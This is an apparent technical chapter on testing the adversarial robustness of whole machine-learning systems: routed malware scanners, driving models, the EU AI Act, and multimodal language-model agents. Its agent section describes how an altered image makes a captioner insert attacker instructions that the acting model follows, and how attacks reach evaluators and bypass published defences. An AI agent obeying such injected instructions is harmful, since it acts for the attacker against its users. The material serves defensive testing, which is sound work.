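The evidence for a hardware effect is thin. Only one of four pulse-based detectors failed this way, and Kang and Baek ran it on ordinary graphics processors, not on the chips themselves. When they reduced an ordinary detector's numerical precision to 8 or 4 bits, it still failed by losing detections. Converting a network evidently doesn't always change how it fails, but testing the original can't rule out a change.

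### What makes a system safer or weaker than its network

A system is safer than its network if harm requires several wrong outputs together, or if another component can prevent the harm without relying on the network. It is less safe if one wrong output is enough to cause harm, or if its other protections work only when the network is right. The same car can be safer against attacks that hide signs and less safe against attacks that fake them, because it remembers the signs it has detected.

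The design of a router shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose a PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 40%. These rates are invented, since Google doesn't publish them. If an attacker gets 90% of malicious PDFs sent to the wrong scanner, the system catches

$$0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 45.5\%$$

of them, although nobody has attacked a scanner. If the service instead ran the PDF scanner on every file and blocked whatever it flagged, misrouting would have no effect and the rate would stay at 95% or above. That is more expensive, and avoiding the expense was the reason for having a router.

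Adding components helps less if they fail on the same inputs. If a file has to pass two checks, each check lets 10% of malicious files through, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If the checks always fail on the same files, 10% get past both. An attacker will look for files that pass both, so failure rates from ordinary malware aren't enough to determine how much protection the second check adds.

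In driving, each steering decision changes what the camera sees next. *AD²* (2026) warns that errors can build up in this loop, and notes that researchers have rarely tested complete driving systems under attack with the loop running. The loop can help an attacker. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time.

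Newer driving models also leave fewer separate components to correct a mistake. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, that generate both a chain of reasoning and the car's planned path. In closed-loop simulation, attacks on the path succeeded 72.0% of the time against Alpamayo1 and 48.0% against Alpamayo1.5. Attacks that changed the meaning of the reasoning succeeded 48–62% of the time against Alpamayo1 and 40–44% against Alpamayo1.5. These rates count manipulated outputs, not crashes, but successful attacks typically caused new safety violations in the simulated drive. The earlier stop-sign tests found zero violations, but that result can't be assumed to hold for these models, because their output is already the path the car is meant to follow.

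## How to test the whole system

A system test starts with the harm the operator wants to prevent and traces it back to the inputs an outsider controls. Part of the evidence for testing this way comes from *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which studied machine learning software with millions of users, with full access to its code and models. The vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so improving each model wouldn't have fixed them. For example, when one model let an invalid input through, the models after it had to process data outside the range they were built for.

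Evtimov and colleagues measure success by the attacker's work factor, a computer security term for the resources an attack takes, rather than by robust accuracy. They want to raise it until the attack isn't worth the effort. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter, so Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They cite the query-history detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner as an example.

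The paper names no product and gives no counts, so readers can't tell how common these faults were. It also plays down the threat that the usual small, computed changes pose to deployed systems, but the later Gmail study used gradients to choose byte changes that got a malicious file through a live service.

People who build these systems often describe models as parts of something larger. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and asked them to draw one of their projects. Eleven described a sequence of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five included the surrounding system. The count of eleven is weak evidence because the interviewers had asked about the project's pipeline. The interviews also suggest that a specific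 person needs to be responsible for the system test, since four of the 15 considered attacks on machine learning somebody else's responsibility.

### The procedure

1. Define the harm at the system's output.
2. Draw the path from the outside input to that harm.
3. Record what an outsider can see and change at each component.
4. Run white-box tests on each learned component.
5. Use the errors found there to design end-to-end tests, which submit inputs where an outsider would and judge the final effect.
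6. Repeat the tests when any component changes.

A hypothetical mail service with a layout like Gmail's runs a secret first check for known malware, then routes each attachment by file type to a private scanner for that type. The service fails the end-to-end test if a malicious attachment reaches the recipient's computer and runs there. Getting the file type wrong doesn't count as a failure by itself.

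The drawing should include everything on the path, whether or not it learns from data: unpacking, resizing, score thresholds, stored history, human reviewers and any loop that sends an output back as a new input. Several of the five assumptions behind single-network tests fail in these parts of the system.

### Why access is usually mixed

Developers often combine a downloaded model with private code and a model that another company hosts, so the tester can't describe the system as simply white-box or black-box. In the mail service, the router has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, but it sits behind a secret filter.

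| Component | What an outsider sees | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Only whether the file arrives | Any byte of the file |
| Router | Parameters, gradients and scores, on a downloaded copy | The bytes it reads, as long as the file still works |
| Scanner | Only whether the file arrives | Any byte, and the choice of scanner by fooling the router |
| Recipient's computer | Everything, on a similar computer | Nothing |

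The open component also makes the secret ones easier to attack. If the service blocks a file, the outsider can't see which component blocked it, but can run the same file through the downloaded router. If the router gives the wrong type, the routing attack worked, and either the first check or the scanner for that type must have blocked the file. Testing only through the mail service would underestimate this outsider, and a white-box test of all three components would give the tester access that the outsider lacks.

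### From component errors to end-to-end tests

The tester should still run white-box tests on the private scanner, even though outsiders can't. These tests should look for errors that contribute to the harm. For the router, that means labelling a malicious PDF as something else, not labelling a harmless photograph as a PDF.

An error in a component may not cause an error in the system. Mohaisen and Chen (2019), in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, criticise attacks on malware detectors that add noise to the numbers a detector extracts from a file, such as byte counts. As with the impossible spectrograms described earlier, there may be no working file that produces the altered numbers. Mohaisen and Chen therefore want tests to measure more than misclassification, for example whether the altered program still runs.

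The tester turns each candidate into a real input, submits it at the front of the system and checks whether the harm occurs. The tester also submits two controls: the unaltered malicious input, to measure how often the system fails without an attack, and a copy with a random change of the same size, to check whether the attack's particular choice of bytes or pixels mattered.

### Multiplying the component rates

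After testing the components, it is tempting to calculate the system's failure rate instead of measuring it. Suppose the first check misses 80% of attacks, the router is wrong on 90%, and the scanner that receives the misrouted file misses 50%. The product is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 36\%.$$

This is correct only if the tester measured each rate on inputs that had passed the previous stage. Writing $A$, $B$ and $C$ for getting past the first check, fooling the router and getting past the scanner, the rule is

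$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\; P(B \mid A)\; P(C \mid A, B).$$

Out of 1,000 malicious files, 800 pass the first check, 720 of those go to the wrong scanner, and 360 of those get through.

Testing each component separately usually doesn't measure how often the whole system fails. If the tester runs the same 1,000 files against each component on its own, 800 get past the first check, 900 fool the router and 500 get past the scanner. Those totals don't show how many files do all three. The number is at least 200, because the components stop at most 200 + 100 + 500 = 800 different files, and at most 500, because only 500 get past the scanner. The system's failure rate by this route could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

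Even the 20% no longer holds if each test used its own altered version of every file. Suppose the first check rejects any file with more than 10 bytes changed from a known malicious file, and fooling the router takes at least 13 changed bytes. The tester can get past the first check with small changes and fool the router with large ones, so the success rate in each test may be high. But no single file can do both, so the success rate by this route is zero.

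A partial conflict gives a figure in between. If only 30% of the files that pass the first check can also fool the router, the product falls to $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 12\%$.

The product also leaves out other routes to the same harm. A file that the router identifies correctly may still get past the right scanner. If that scanner misses 5% of such files, this route adds $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.4$ percentage points to the original 36%. If the first two conditions never hold together, this is the only route left, and the failure rate is $0.8 \times 0.05 = 4\%$.

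The 36% figure may also be too low an estimate of a persistent attacker's chance of success. Someone who can send three versions of a file needs only one to get through. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.64^3 \approx 74\%$. Versions of the same file probably tend to fail together, so the true chance is likely to be lower than 74%.

To find out whether one input can satisfy every condition, the attack has to search for all of them together. Let $g_k(x')$ measure how far the input $x'$ is from meeting condition $k$, with a negative value once $x'$ meets it. The attack then solves

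$$\min_{x'} \; \max_k \; g_k(x'),$$

and succeeds when the result is below zero. The maximum makes the attack work on whichever condition is furthest from being met, which avoids the weakness of summed goals that Tramèr and colleagues found in attacks on defences with detectors. The tester has to put the $g_k$ on comparable scales, and for a secret component must estimate $g_k$ from a surrogate or from queries.

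Evtimov and colleagues recommend adding models that check one another, but list as an open question whether one input can fool both a filter and the model behind it.

### Language-model agents as graphs

An agent is a system in which a language model, a network that generates text, carries out a task by taking actions such as clicking and typing on a website. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, represent an agent as a graph in which points are components and arrows are the outputs they pass on. Each arrow's weight is the share of runs in which that output would achieve the attacker's goal if every downstream component followed it.

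In their example, a captioner turns pictures into text for the acting model, which chooses the agent's actions. If 80% of the captions contain the attacker's instruction, the captioner's arrow has a weight of 0.8. If the acting model follows the instruction in half of those captions, its arrow has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two rates can be multiplied because the second is measured only on captions that contain the instruction.

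One study tested agents on 200 tasks in shopping, classified-advertisement and forum websites. The attacker could alter one picture of their own, such as a product photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256. The picture covered less than 5% of the page. In one agent, an open-weight captioner described the pictures for GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed model. The white-box attack on the captioner put the attacker's text into 92% of captions, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks, so testing the captioner alone would have overstated the attack's success rate about threefold.

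The open captioner still made the agent easier to attack. Without it, the attacker had to build the altered picture on surrogate models and hope that it transferred to GPT-4o, which worked in 10% of tasks. Developers add captioners to improve an agent's ordinary performance, but this one also gave the attacker white-box access to part of an otherwise closed system.

Wu and colleagues then added a second component to the agent with the captioner. One version had an evaluator, which reviews the finished attempt and can trigger one more. Another had a value function, which scores several possible actions so that the agent can pick the best. The success rate without either was 31%.

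| What the attack reached | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| The acting model only | 25% | 26% |
| The acting model and the added component | 36% | 38% |
| The added component only | 8% | 8% |

Both additions helped when the attack couldn't reach them and did harm when it could. Testing only the case in the first row would have made them both look like defences.

The 25% also shows how a loop complicates the multiplication. The acting model went wrong in 31% of first attempts, and the evaluator accepted more than half of these, or 18% of all first attempts. Multiplying the acting model's error rate by the evaluator's acceptance rate for wrong attempts gives only this 18%. The other 7 percentage points came from second attempts, which happened only because the evaluator had rejected the first.

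These results partly answer the question Evtimov and colleagues left open. In the middle row, the acting model and the evaluator weren't independent, because both received a misleading caption from the attacked captioner. One altered picture could therefore mislead both.

A check with its own source of information worked better. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o caption each picture separately and overrule any text that disagreed with its caption, which cut the success of the captioner attack to almost zero. But attacks built on surrogate models had earlier corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so Wu and colleagues calculate that an attacker who targeted the check could succeed in at most 38% of tasks. This bound applies only to the attack they measured, and a better attack on GPT-4o's captions would raise it.

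All these rates are also conditional, because every run began on the page with the attacker's content and used a task that an agent had already completed without an attack. If an agent reached that page in only a tenth of ordinary sessions, a rate of 31% would fall to about 3% of sessions. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are less useful today than the method.

Defences for language models have warranted as much scepticism as defences for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

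Companies also test language-model products as whole systems through red teaming, in which a team imitates real attackers. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that Microsoft's team had carried out 80 such operations on 100 products since 2021. Of these products, 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (assistants built into other software). A team that tested only models would have covered about a quarter of the list, though the breakdown reflects what Microsoft chose to test and doesn't show where the worst faults were.

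### Testing again after a change

A system can change without anyone retraining a network. A new version of an image library may resize photographs differently, an operator may move a threshold, or a supplier may update a hosted model without notice. The tester should save every successful attack and rerun it after each change. This catches old faults that return, but the tester has to search for new attacks to find any faults the change introduced.

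The graph reduces the retesting needed after a component is replaced. An arrow's weight depends only on the components before it, so a new evaluator doesn't change the captioner's weight. Replacing the captioner can change every weight after it. This holds only for a fixed attack, because an attacker who knows about the new evaluator may alter the picture differently.

Updates can also leave two versions in service. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that processed stored model outputs and had to keep the old model running until the new one had produced enough data. A vulnerability in the old model could remain in service long after its replacement was ready, and a test of the new version alone would miss it. They found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and protect it with separate defences that the operator can update quickly. Each defence is then another component that the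 tester has to draw, attack and retest.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also sets its robustness requirement for the system. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It includes adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures should address.

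These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law now in force, postponed them.

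The article doesn't specify an appropriate level, a norm, a perturbation limit or a list of attacks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research, partly to help with future standards and methods of measurement. Until such standards exist, a developer can't tell from the article whether a robust accuracy of 46.5% is enough. Even a higher figure for the network wouldn't establish compliance, because the duty covers the whole system. It is also hard to show with a single test before release that the system will perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, as the article requires.

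### What end-to-end tests cost

End-to-end tests are slow. Measuring a success rate near 36% to within three percentage points takes about 980 trials. If each trial is an agent task or a simulated drive that lasts five minutes, the test takes 82 hours. Rare faults also need many trials. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Providers of hosted models also charge for every query. Wu and colleagues ran their evaluator tests on a single type of agent to stay within their budget.

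The results are also hard to reproduce. A language model may give different answers to the same input, a supplier may replace a hosted model between two runs, and a detector that keeps a history may treat the second run as a continuation of the first. The tester can record versions and random seeds and clear stored history before each trial, but only on a test copy. On a live service, the tester cannot control other people's traffic or the operator's changes.

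Finally, an end-to-end result doesn't show which component failed. The agent's 31% came from a captioner that was fooled 92% of the time and an acting model that followed about a third of the false captions. The result would have been the same if the captioner had been fooled a third of the time and the acting model had followed 92% of the false captions, but the main fix would then be to make the acting model less likely to follow false captions, rather than to improve the captioner. A developer who logs every component's output during the test can usually find the cause. Outside testers don't have these logs, so the developer should run at least some of the end-to-end tests, starting with attacks that have already worked for outside testers.
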